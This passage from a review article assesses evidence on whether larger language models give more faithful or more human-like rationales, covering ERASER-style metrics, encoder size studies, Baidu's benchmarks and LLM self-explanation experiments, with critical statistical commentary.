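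Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, object that such a copy shows whether an explanation would be faithful if the model understood altered inputs, not whether it is faithful to the model people use. *ICE* keeps the model unchanged and compares each rationale with 50 random selections of the same size. If removing any words causes a large drop, the random selections will also score well, and the rationale's score will not stand out from theirs. DeYoung and colleagues also published scores for random orders, but they averaged them over a dataset and did not use them to test each rationale.

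In one experiment, Basu and Chakraborty scored individual steps in the written reasoning of large language models. Their verdict on comprehensiveness differed in 53 of 120 cases from an ERASER-style verdict, which counted any score above 0.5 as favorable. In 49 of those cases, only the ERASER-style verdict was favorable. One model scored 0.86 for comprehensiveness on SST-2 but beat only 20% of the random selections. ERASER has no pass mark, so the number of disagreements depends on Basu and Chakraborty's choice of 0.5.

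*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model has been trained on inputs changed in that way. By this standard, the usual ERASER scores could not establish faithfulness for a classifier trained only on whole texts.

### Staying within one model

The simplest remedy is to compare attribution methods only on the same model. This avoids most of the trouble with limits and default predictions, because they are then the same for every method. Crothers and colleagues consider such comparisons a legitimate use of masking tests. *Normalized AOPC* supports this view, since its normalization rarely changed the order of methods within a model.

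The altered texts are still unfamiliar to the model, however, and the choice of alteration can decide which method scores better. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven generative models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, either deleting words or replacing them with words from other texts. For one of these models, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, they compared attention and gradients on e-SNLI. With deletion, attention beat 86.4% of random selections and gradients beat 83.7%. With replacement, attention beat only 42.6%, which is worse than chance, while gradients stayed at 83.4%. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap between them as a sign of uncertainty.

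A comparison within one model also cannot show how faithfulness changes with model size. To measure that, a researcher would need to train small and large versions in the same way on masked texts, adjust the scores for each version's limits, and repeat the training with several random starts. Madsen and colleagues' training worked for both sizes of RoBERTa, so at least the first step is feasible.

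## Do larger fine-tuned encoders highlight more of what people highlight?

Plausibility is easier to compare between models than faithfulness, because the human highlights stay the same whichever model a researcher tests. Between 2021 and 2024, several groups compared the plausibility of small and large encoders, which are models such as BERT and RoBERTa that read a text. Researchers fine-tune these models to classify texts by training them further on labeled examples. Plausibility did not consistently rise with model size, and in some studies it fell. The largest models tested had a few hundred million parameters, which is very small for a language model today.

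### Sixteen encoders on three datasets

In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) compared 16 encoders. They found that larger models mostly agreed less with people, which was the opposite of what they had expected.

Jakobsen and colleagues collected new human rationales for parts of three datasets: 500 questions from ERASER's version of CoS-E, 480 sentences from DynaSent (customer reviews) and 263 sentences from SST-2 (film reviews). Annotators chose a label themselves and then marked the words that supported it, whereas rationale datasets usually give annotators the correct label and ask them to justify it. One person from each of six demographic groups annotated each text. To avoid comparing rationales for different answers, the researchers used only the texts on which all six annotators chose the same label, which left 161 questions from CoS-E, 209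 sentences from DynaSent and 152 from SST-2.

The models range in size from ALBERT-base, with about 12 million parameters, to DeBERTaV3-large, with about 435 million. Jakobsen and colleagues fine-tuned every model with the same standard settings and applied two attribution methods. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the output, dividing its score among the parts of each layer until it reaches the input tokens. The model's rationale consisted of the highest-scoring tokens, in the same proportion that people in each group had marked, which was about 30% on average.

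The table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and its token F1. A negative number means that larger models' highlights tended to match people's less closely.

| Dataset | Attention rollout | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| SST-2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| CoS-E | −0.4 | 0.5 |

With attention rollout, agreement with human rationales fell as models got larger on all three datasets. With LRP, it fell only on DynaSent and rose on CoS-E. Whether larger models agreed more or less with people on CoS-E therefore depended on how the researchers extracted rationales from the same models. Larger models were generally better at predicting the labels, so better classification did not reliably bring better agreement on evidence.

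Five of the six correlations were statistically significant in the paper's tests (all except the 0.0), but the tests probably overstate the certainty. Each of the 16 models contributed six scores, one per demographic group, for a total of 96 data points. A model's six scores are not independent, since a model that agrees poorly with one group will tend to agree poorly with the others. With 16 independent points, a correlation of −0.4 would have a p-value of about 0.12, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the correlation of 0.5 on CoS-E would be borderline.

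It is also unclear whether size caused the differences, because the 16 models come from several families with different designs and pretraining. ALBERT, for example, reuses the same parameters in every layer, so ALBERT-base counts as the smallest model even though it has as many layers as BERT-base. Four of the smaller models were distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate a larger model. One of them, DistilRoBERTa, had a token F1 of 0.36 with LRP, compared with an average of 0.29 for all 16 models, and was consistently the best on both sentiment datasets.

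Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that distilled models agree better with people overall, but this conclusion depends on DistilRoBERTa and one other model. The smaller MiniLM model scored 0.31, the larger one scored 0.27, and DistilBERT matched the average of 0.29.

LRP's average token F1 of 0.29 is about what random highlighting would score. If people mark 30% of a text and a model marks 30% at random, precision and recall are both about 0.30, and so is F1. People from different groups agreed with one another much better, with average scores of 0.54 to 0.58. A method that hardly identifies human evidence in any of the models is a weak basis for deciding which model size identifies it best.

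### Whose evidence the models matched

Jakobsen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models agree better with some people than with others. They recruited Black, Latino and White annotators, with each group divided into people under 36 and over 37. They excluded those who failed an attention check or whose answers about themselves did not match their recruitment profile. This left 744 people, who each annotated about ten texts.

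On the two sentiment datasets, the models generally agreed better with older annotators than with younger ones of the same ethnicity. The exception was White annotators on SST-2, where the models agreed better with the younger group. Jakobsen and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a bias toward older and White annotators. There were no large group differences on CoS-E.

For a typical model, the gap in token F1 between the best-matched and worst-matched annotator groups was 0.054. This is not much smaller than DistilRoBERTa's lead over the average model, so the choice of annotators can matter almost as much as the choice of model. The gap did not shrink or grow with model size, although larger models classified better.

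The amount of text that each group marked may explain part of the age difference. A model's rationale had the same length as the group's average rationale, so a group that marked more text would agree more with even a random selection. These are the average shares:

| Annotators | DynaSent | SST-2 | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, older | 33.7% | 32.1% | 31.9% |
| Black, younger | 32.5% | 25.1% | 32.9% |
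| Latino, older | 31.5% | 30.7% | 34.1% |
| Latino, younger | 29.8% | 27.8% | 32.2% |
| White, older | 34.7% | 29.1% | 33.3% |
| White, younger | 29.1% | 32.7% | 33.6% |

On the sentiment datasets, the models always matched the age group that marked more text better than the other, including in the exception among White annotators on SST-2. On CoS-E, where the models showed no large group differences, the groups marked nearly equal shares of the text. On SST-2, chance alone would give older Black annotators a lead of about 0.07 in token F1 over younger Black annotators, which is more than the typical gap between groups. The models may still match some people's evidence better, but showing this would require correcting token F1 for chance.

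This problem does not affect the comparison of model sizes, because every model highlighted the same share of text for a given group. But it means a model's plausibility score depends on whom the researchers recruited, which cannot be seen from a single set of highlights, as in most of ERASER.

### Four sizes of one encoder

Comparing models from one family removes many of the differences in design and pretraining. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) compared four versions of DeBERTaV3, an encoder that improves on BERT's design. The versions have 22, 44, 86 and 304 million parameters, not counting the vectors that represent the vocabulary. They still differ somewhat in design, since the 22-million version has 12 layers and the 44-million version has six wider ones.

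All four models had been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Heyen and colleagues computed LIME rationales for 100 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and 100 questions from CoS-E. They compared these with the human highlights using the plain IOU of the two sets of tokens, not ERASER's IOU F1.

| Parameters | IOU, e-SNLI | Accuracy, e-SNLI | IOU, CoS-E | Accuracy, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
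| 22 million | 0.282 | 92.0% | 0.233 | 33.1% |
| 44 million | 0.259 | 92.2% | 0.231 | 33.6% |
| 86 million | 0.254 | 93.1% | 0.235 | 35.9% |
| 304 million | 0.256 | 93.2% | 0.230 | 37.8% |

Larger models were more accurate, but their rationales did not agree better with human highlights. The rationales did score better than random highlights of the same length, which would have an IOU of about 0.10 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on CoS-E. Unlike the LRP scores, the scores for these rationales leave some room to detect a difference between models.

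On e-SNLI, the largest model scored 0.026 lower than the smallest. But each score has a standard error of about 0.017, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the errors are independent, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.07 to a gain of about 0.02. On CoS-E, the range is from a loss of about 0.04 to a gain of about 0.03. These results rule out a large improvement but not a small one.

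A study would need roughly 1,100 texts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02 on e-SNLI, or fewer if the models tend to score high and low on the same texts. Heyen and colleagues used 100 because LIME runs the model many times for each text. For the 100 CoS-E questions, LIME took 35 minutes with the smallest model and over four and a half hours with the largest.

Another weakness of the CoS-E result is that, in most cases, it compares evidence for two different answers. LIME explained the answer that the model chose, while the human highlights supported the correct answer. None of the models had been trained on CoS-E, and even the largest chose the wrong answer more than 60% of the time, compared with 80% for random guessing among the five options. Highlights that were good evidence for a model's wrong answer would get no credit.

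The e-SNLI results are less affected, because every model was right over 90% of the time. But the largest and smallest models differed in accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, so if agreement improves with a model's ability to do the task, it should improve very little here. Neutral pairs had the lowest agreement for every model, perhaps partly because annotators could not highlight the premise in those pairs. For each of the three labels, agreement was slightly lower for the largest model than for the smallest, but with only 32 to 35 pairs per label, none of these differences is clear.

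The largest model also had the highest comprehensiveness on both datasets. It scored 0.778 on e-SNLI, against 0.726 for the smallest model, and 0.391 on CoS-E, against 0.304. Heyen and colleagues did not normalize these scores for each model's limits, so the rise is weak evidence of greater faithfulness. On MNLI, a third dataset of sentence pairs, the increase came entirely from contradictions, where comprehensiveness rose from 0.810 for the smallest model to 0.939 for the largest. For entailment and neutral pairs, the two models' scores differed by less than 0.01.

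Heyen and colleagues suggest that the flat plausibility scores are a sign of a growing mismatch between LIME's rationales and the models' internal processes. Their experiment does not establish this, because a faithful rationale can still disagree with human highlights. They acknowledge that their explanation seems to conflict with the rise in comprehensiveness.

### Mixed results from Baidu's benchmarks

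Researchers at Baidu built three benchmarks that compare base and large versions of encoders. The results are mixed, even within the same model family.

In the earliest study, *DUTRUST*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that the larger model agreed better with people. They collected 1,502 Chinese texts that users had submitted to a sentiment analysis service, and had people write an altered version of each to test the models. They fine-tuned two sizes of ERNIE, Baidu's counterpart to BERT. ERNIE-large had a higher token F1 than ERNIE-base with all three attribution methods: 0.398 against 0.378 with LIME, 0.378 against 0.351 with integrated gradients, and 0.279 against 0.246 with attention. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. ERNIE-large was also more accurate on these texts, at 68.2% against 65.2%. The researchers concluded that agreement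 with people mostly rises with accuracy, especially among models with the same architecture.

People marked 29% of the text on average, so random highlights would have a token F1 of roughly 0.29. Neither size of ERNIE beat that with attention, which makes the attention results weak evidence. The results for LIME and integrated gradients are more informative, but the gains from size are only 0.020 and 0.027, respectively.

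The study also tested SKEP, which has the same size and architecture as ERNIE-large but extra pretraining on sentiment. It scored 0.008 higher than ERNIE-large with integrated gradients, 0.017 higher with attention and 0.005 lower with LIME. In this study, differences in pretraining can therefore change agreement almost as much as differences in size.

A year later, an overlapping group, Wang, Shen and colleagues, obtained different results with more tasks and two languages in *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (2022). They collected about 2,000 pairs of original and reworded texts for each of three tasks in English and Chinese: judging sentiment, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. The English sentiment data came from SST and the Movie Reviews dataset also used in ERASER.

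The human rationales were meant to be exhaustive but contain no unnecessary words. Language students marked all the evidence and divided it into sets, each of which was enough on its own to support the label. Experienced staff checked their work and returned poor rationales for correction. A model's rationale was scored against the set it matched best, so a model did not lose points for giving only one of several good reasons.

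The table shows token F1 for a recurrent network (an LSTM) and two sizes of RoBERTa. The percentages in the first column are the average share of text that people marked, and random highlights would score roughly the same.

| Task (share marked) | Attribution method | LSTM | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English sentiment (20%) | Integrated gradients | 0.369 | 0.374 | 0.350 |
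| | Attention | 0.366 | 0.332 | 0.233 |
| | LIME | 0.366 | 0.415 | 0.414 |
| English similarity (50%) | Integrated gradients | 0.541 | 0.529 | 0.527 |
| | Attention | 0.496 | 0.665 | 0.568 |
| | LIME | 0.545 | 0.587 | 0.612 |
| English reading (10%) | Integrated gradients | 0.407 | 0.421 | 0.180 |
| | Attention | 0.199 | 0.226 | 0.266 |
| Chinese sentiment (28%) | Integrated gradients | 0.382 | 0.352 | 0.379 |
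| | Attention | 0.240 | 0.257 | 0.307 |
| | LIME | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.390 |
| Chinese similarity (67%) | Integrated gradients | 0.682 | 0.719 | 0.718 |
| | Attention | 0.727 | 0.672 | 0.680 |
| | LIME | 0.748 | 0.773 | 0.768 |
| Chinese reading (10%) | Integrated gradients | 0.199 | 0.340 | 0.252 |
| | Attention | 0.027 | 0.285 | 0.285 |

Wang, Shen and colleagues report that in English, RoBERTa-base agrees better with people than RoBERTa-large, based on integrated gradients and attention. This is true in five of the six comparisons, but the larger model agreed better with attention on the reading task. The LIME results also do not support a general advantage for the smaller model, because the two sizes were practically equal on sentiment and the larger one agreed better on similarity.

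The biggest drop was on the English reading task, where agreement between integrated gradients and people fell from 0.421 to 0.180. Wang, Shen and colleagues also measured how consistently each method ranked the words of a text and its reworded version. On this task, the consistency of integrated gradients fell from 66.9 out of a maximum of 100 for RoBERTa-base to 18.0 for RoBERTa-large. The rankings for the larger model were very unstable, so their low agreement with people may reflect a failure of integrated gradients more than a difference in what the two models relied on.

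RoBERTa-large was also not clearly the better classifier in English. On the benchmark's own texts, it led by 1.6 percentage points on sentiment and 0.5 on similarity. On the standard test data, it was slightly behind the smaller model, with 91.3% against 92.1% on sentiment and 91.4% against 91.5% on similarity. It had a larger lead on the reading task, but which model size matched people better on that task depended on the attribution method.

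### Did the much simpler LSTM do as well?

Wang, Shen and colleagues describe the LSTM as comparable to the RoBERTa models in interpretability, though much less accurate. On English sentiment, the LSTM classified 78.2% of the texts correctly and RoBERTa-large 95.4%. The LSTM's highlights agreed with people's slightly better than RoBERTa-large's did with integrated gradients, and much better with attention. In DuTrust, the LSTM's highlights also agreed with people's better than those of both sizes of ERNIE with these two methods.

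Attention is a different quantity in the two kinds of model, which weakens the evidence that a weak model can match a strong one on rationale quality. For sentiment, the LSTM's attention comes from comparing its representation of the whole text with its representation of each word, while RoBERTa's is the average of the last layer's attention weights from a special token that represents the whole text. A difference in scores may therefore reflect these definitions as well as the models.

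LIME works the same way on both kinds of model because it only needs their predictions. With LIME, the larger Transformer scored higher than the LSTM in all five available comparisons, four from the fine-grained benchmark and one from DuTrust. The margins range from 0.004 on the benchmark's Chinese sentiment texts to 0.067 on English similarity. These results weaken the claim that the LSTM finds human-like evidence equally well, but they don't isolate the effect of size, because the Transformers also had far more pretraining.

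### Models without fine-tuning

Baidu's third benchmark produced the most consistent advantage for a smaller model, but the models tested were not fine-tuned classifiers. In *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked pretrained encoders to fill in a missing word. One English item hides the name of the country directly east of Belgium. People marked the words needed to work out the answer. The benchmark has separate items for grammar, word meaning, factual knowledge, commonsense reasoning and arithmetic.

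Shen and colleagues compared the two sizes of ERNIE on the Chinese items:

| Type of item | Base, attention | Large, attention | Base, integrated gradients | Large, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Word meaning | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Factual knowledge | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

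ERNIE-base had the higher token F1 in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other. In DuTrust, by contrast, ERNIE-large did better with the same two attribution methods. The results do not directly contradict each other because the tasks differ, but they show that a consistent finding about one model family may not carry over to a different task.

The knowledge and arithmetic scores are hard to interpret because the models could barely do these tasks. ERNIE-large's first choice was correct for 4.3% of the knowledge items and 0.5% of the arithmetic items. Its token F1 of 0.71 on knowledge therefore mostly measures whether it gave weight to the right words when it predicted the wrong word. On grammar, word meaning and reasoning, ERNIE-large was more accurate than ERNIE-base by 2.4 to 5.5 points but agreed less with people, so poor task performance cannot explain the whole result.

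Models of the same size could differ even more. On grammar with attention, the base-sized models scored 0.35 (BERT), 0.38 (RoBERTa) and 0.50 (ERNIE), a spread of 0.15, compared with a gap of 0.10 between the two sizes of ERNIE. Shen and colleagues could not test larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa because the published versions lacked the parameters needed to predict missing words, so the evidence that the smaller size does better comes only from ERNIE.

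### "No gain" is better supported than "small is better"

Comparisons within one model family are the best evidence about size, because the models differ in fewer other ways. DuTrust, the fine-grained benchmark and Heyen and colleagues' study contain 21 such comparisons of fine-tuned encoders, counting only the smallest and largest versions that each study tested. The table shows how often each size agreed better with people.

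| Attribution method | Smaller model higher | Larger model higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Attention | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 1 |

The smaller models have a slight lead, but five of their 11 wins are by 0.005 or less, while every win for a larger model is by at least 0.008. The smaller models' biggest wins all come from attention or integrated gradients on the fine-grained benchmark. If small models had a general advantage, it should also appear with LIME, but the results there are nearly even.

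The nine wins for larger models do not show a general advantage for size. Six of them come from Chinese sentiment, where the larger model won with every method in both benchmarks. Those two benchmarks drew their texts from the same pool of 60,000 user submissions, so their results are not independent. On English sentiment, the smaller model did better with all three methods, though only by 0.001 with LIME. It is unclear why the results differ between the two languages, because the texts, the pretraining and the share of text marked differ too.

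The 21 comparisons are not independent, because several attribution methods explain the same trained model. If that model happened to learn the task in an unusual way, all of its scores would be affected. Heyen and colleagues used one fine-tuned copy of each size for e-SNLI. In Glockner and colleagues' experiments on MultiRC, agreement with people varied widely between training runs of an identical model, which suggests that several copies would be needed to separate the effect of size from luck.

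The choice of attribution method can also matter more than model size. On English sentiment, switching from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large changed token F1 by 0.001 with LIME, while switching from LIME to attention changed it by 0.181 for RoBERTa-large. DeYoung and colleagues found similarly large differences between attention and gradients in their original experiments. A plausibility score depends on both the model and the method, and a method that works well for a small model may work badly for a large one.

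The range of sizes was narrow as well. RoBERTa's large version is about three times the size of its base version, and DeBERTaV3's largest version is 14 times the size of its smallest. All had well under a billion parameters. If agreement improves slowly with size, or only once models become much more capable, these experiments would probably not detect it. Heyen and colleagues also note that leading models already had billions of parameters and that the effect on explanations at that scale was still unexplored.

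### Later work on encoders

Research since 2024 has added some related evidence, but no one seems to have done a full replication with more model sizes, more texts and repeated training runs.

*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) studied classifiers trained to agree with human rationales. The main experiments used the small encoders DistilBERT and BERT-Mini, and further experiments used BERT-Large on two datasets, including HateXplain. Training improved BERT-Large's agreement with only a minor loss of accuracy, and the trade-off between the two was similar in shape to that of the smaller models. Size therefore did not seem to determine whether a model could learn to give more human-like rationales. These results do not show which size agrees better without such training.

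According to *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), a 2024 study comparing RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, and Vicuna, a generative model with 13 billion, also found no clear effect of size on plausibility or faithfulness. The results depended strongly on the dataset and the attribution method. More fine-tuning data usually improved plausibility but not faithfulness. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, which could have masked an effect of size.

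In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026), RoBERTa models had some of the best agreement with human rationales. Several BERT models did better on "circuit retention", which is how well part of the network can reproduce the behavior of the whole. The paper compared model families, not sizes, but it again shows that a model's rank can depend on which aspect of its explanations is measured.

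The clearest recent evidence that size helps comes from generative models that explain their own answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger ones gave explanations closer to human rationales.

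## Do larger generative language models point to more human-like evidence?

A generative language model writes its answer as text, so a researcher can ask it which words led to that answer. The model's account of its own prediction is called a self-explanation. It may be a list of words, a few sentences of reasoning, or an edited version of the input text that should get a different answer.

With an attribution method, the researcher decides how many of the top-scoring tokens count as the rationale. When a model lists the words itself, the number of words depends on its output unless the prompt fixes it, and the list may include words that are not in the text. A plain list has no ranking, so AUPRC does not apply, and rewording the prompt slightly can change the list. Most importantly, an attribution method derives the rationale from the model's predictions or internal numbers, whereas a self-explanation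 is more generated text. A model that has learned how people justify their judgments could name the words a person would name, whether or not it relied on them.

### Editing a text to change the model's own answer

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, which researchers in Athens and Lisbon released in September 2026, tested ten open models on ERASER's Movie Reviews and e-SNLI datasets. Four were from Meta's Llama 3 series and six from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series. They ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the largest had over 200 times as many as the largest version of BERT.

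The researchers asked the model to classify a text, edit it as little as possible so that the classifier would give the opposite label, and then classify its edited version. They counted the edit as faithful if the label changed. The flip rate is the share of texts for which it did. For e-SNLI, they used only two labels, entailment and no entailment.

They also wanted to know whether the edits fell on the evidence that people had marked. Their measure, evidence-supported modification precision, compares the original text with the edited one and counts every replaced, deleted or inserted word:

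edit precision = (edits inside human-marked evidence) / (all edits)

One of the paper's sample texts is "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." Suppose a person marked "dull", "predictable" and "failed to engage" as evidence, five words in total. The table shows how two of the paper's sample edits score against these marks.

| Edited text | Words changed | Changed words that are marked | Edit precision | Token F1 |
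|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience." | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The first edit has higher precision, but the second has higher token F1. Edit precision ignores recall, so a model that changes a single marked word and nothing else gets a perfect score. The researchers chose precision because they had asked for minimal edits, and recall would reward broader ones. An edit also has to leave a readable sentence. The second edit removes "the audience" only because it doesn't fit the new ending, but both words count as errors. For these reasons, edit precision cannot be compared directly with the token F1 scores of encoders.

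The table shows the results for the simplest prompt.

| Model | Flip rate, Movie Reviews | Flip rate, e-SNLI | Edit precision, Movie Reviews | Edit precision, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.030 | 0.224 | 0.333 | 0.242 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.437 | 0.207 | 0.403 | 0.349 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.799 | 0.648 | 0.359 | 0.417 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.824 | 0.872 | 0.439 | 0.485 |
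| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.166 | 0.528 | 0.285 | 0.321 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.216 | 0.554 | 0.345 | 0.421 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.648 | 0.800 | 0.331 | 0.500 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.809 | 0.844 | 0.401 | 0.466 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.920 | 0.947 | 0.425 | 0.460 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.543 | 0.493 |

Across both datasets and all three prompts in the study, model size had a rank correlation of 0.87 with flip rate and 0.78 with edit precision. Each doubling of size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in flip rate and 3.2 points in edit precision. Size correlated much more weakly with how much of the original wording survived (0.32) and how close the meaning stayed (0.16). Larger models therefore did not score better just because they changed less text.

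The correlations come from 60 scores, but these reuse the same ten models and two datasets, so the researchers treat the correlations as descriptive evidence. Still, when scores are averaged over the prompts, the largest model in each family had higher edit precision than the smallest on both datasets, by 0.16 to 0.29. Nothing comparable appeared in the studies of fine-tuned encoders, where the largest model often agreed with people no better than the smallest.

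### How much of the gain is about evidence?

Part of the gap between the smallest Llama model and the 70-billion-parameter model is probably due to the smallest model's inability to follow the instruction. It changed its own prediction for only 3% of the film reviews, although it altered about half of the average review with the simplest prompt. A model that rewrote text without regard to evidence would have an edit precision close to the share of text that people marked, which is about 0.27 on e-SNLI. The smallest Llama model scored 0.242.

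Comparing models from 7 or 8 billion parameters upward is more informative, since those models usually managed to change their own predictions. On the film reviews, edit precision with the simplest prompt rose with model size, from 0.331 to 0.543 for Qwen and from 0.359 to 0.439 for Llama. On e-SNLI, it rose from 0.417 to 0.485 for Llama but stayed flat for Qwen, at 0.500 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.493 for the 72-billion-parameter one. Size still seems to help among these models, but less reliably.

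Classification accuracy could also explain some of the gain. The human rationales support the correct label even when the model predicted a different one, as with the CoS-E questions in Heyen and colleagues' study. If a model mistakes a hostile review for a favorable one, its edits to the praise will count as errors. The study does not measure the models' accuracy, so the size of this effect is unknown.

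The e-SNLI prompt may have added some noise, because models could have read its question differently and so done different tasks. In the paper's example, the question is whether the statement "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" does "entail from" the paragraph "An animal is running outside", and the expected answer is yes. This is right if the question means whether the statement implies the paragraph, but the wording more naturally means whether the paragraph implies the statement, which it does not.

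The flip rate is easier to interpret as a measure of a model's competence at the task than of its ability to explain its own answers. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" would change the prediction of almost any good sentiment classifier, so a model can succeed by using general patterns in favorable reviews, without identifying the particular words behind its first answer.

### A prompt that made the edits look more human

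The researchers tried two alternatives to the simplest prompt. In one, the model made its edit in the same conversation in which it had classified the text. In the other, the "rationale-guided" prompt, the model first listed the words responsible for its prediction and then had to change only words from that list. These are the averages over the ten models and both datasets:

| Prompt | Flip rate | Edit precision |
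|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Same conversation | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Rationale-guided | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The rationale-guided prompt had the highest edit precision in 15 of the 20 model-dataset combinations. The same-conversation prompt had the highest flip rate in 12. The researchers conclude that listing the words first makes the edits look more human but less faithful, because the model picks words that resemble evidence to satisfy the prompt.

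On average, the rationale-guided prompt lowered the flip rate compared with the same-conversation prompt, but not compared with the simplest prompt. The trade-off between edit precision and flip rate is clearest in the three largest Qwen models, where listing the words first raised edit precision and lowered the flip rate on both datasets, relative to the simplest prompt. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, edit precision rose from 0.543 to 0.598 while the flip rate fell from 0.940 to 0.829. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, both scores rose.

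Changing the prompt raised average edit precision by about 0.06, the same increase that was associated with quadrupling model size in the regression. A reader comparing models that used different prompts could easily mistake one effect for the other.

### Asking for the words directly

A list of words is closer to an ERASER rationale than an edit is. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compared such lists with attribution scores from the same models. They used 300 test items each from e-SNLI and FEVER, and 100 short biographies from MedicalBios, where the task is to identify a person's medical profession. They tested three open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They also prompted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but could not apply attribution methods to these.

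Every model had to justify the correct label, even if it would have predicted a different one, so that the rationales being compared were all for the same answer. In the main version of the prompt, Fayyaz and colleagues also told the model how many words the annotator had marked. The attribution scores in the table were computed before any fine-tuning, by multiplying each word's gradient by the numbers that represent the word. All scores are F1.

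| Model | e-SNLI, asked | e-SNLI, attribution | FEVER, asked | FEVER, attribution | MedicalBios, asked | MedicalBios, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.46 | – | 0.34 | – | 0.54 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53 | – | 0.43 | – | 0.61 | – |
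| Random words | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

GPT-4 Turbo agreed best with people on all three datasets. This is consistent with the idea that larger models point to more human-like evidence, but it doesn't test the effect of size, because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 Turbo and the model also differs from the open models in its training. Training can make a large difference even between models of similar size. Llama 3 8B is only slightly larger than Llama 2 7B, but it scored 0.10 higher on MedicalBios and 0.08 higher on FEVER, though 0.03 lower on e-SNLI. On MedicalBios, Llama 3 8B came within 0.01 of GPT-4 Turbo.

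On FEVER, the lists from all three open models scored lower than random words. One likely reason is that smaller models often failed to follow the instructions. Fayyaz and colleagues mention lists of the wrong length and words that weren't in the text. Such errors lower agreement even if the model has found the right evidence. Larger models might therefore do better partly because they follow instructions more accurately.

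Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned the open models on each classification task. On e-SNLI, the attribution score in the table rose for every model, most of all for Llama 2, from 0.35 to 0.46. The lists did not improve in the same way. Llama 3's agreement on e-SNLI fell from 0.43 to 0.30, although the model had become much more accurate. After fine-tuning, the best attribution method scored higher than the list in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The effect of fine-tuning on agreement with human evidence therefore depended on whether the researchers calculated the model's evidence by attribution or asked the model to list it.

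In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) studied four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They asked each model to quote the parts of a text that supported its answer, and kept only the cases where the answer was correct. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the quotes agreed with human rationales.

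Agreement varied more between tasks than between models. On English sentences from film reviews, including the 263 that Jakobsen and colleagues had used, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. It fell to just over 0.3 for Mistral on the Danish and Italian translations, and for Gemma on the Danish one. On news articles about forced labor, which averaged 945 tokens, agreement depended on the type of abuse. It was between 0.27 and 0.41 for physical and sexual violence, which has obvious keywords, but between 0.12 and 0.17 for "abuse of vulnerability", which does not. On Climate-Fever, which involves checking climate claims against Wikipedia extracts, kappa was between 0.12 and 0.24. People also found this task hard, with pairs of annotators averaging only 0.36.

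Gemma, the largest of the four, had the highest overall agreement. But each model came from a different family, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size. Gemma also had the lowest average score at classifying the forced-labor articles, which Brandl and Eberle found surprising because its agreement on those articles was high.

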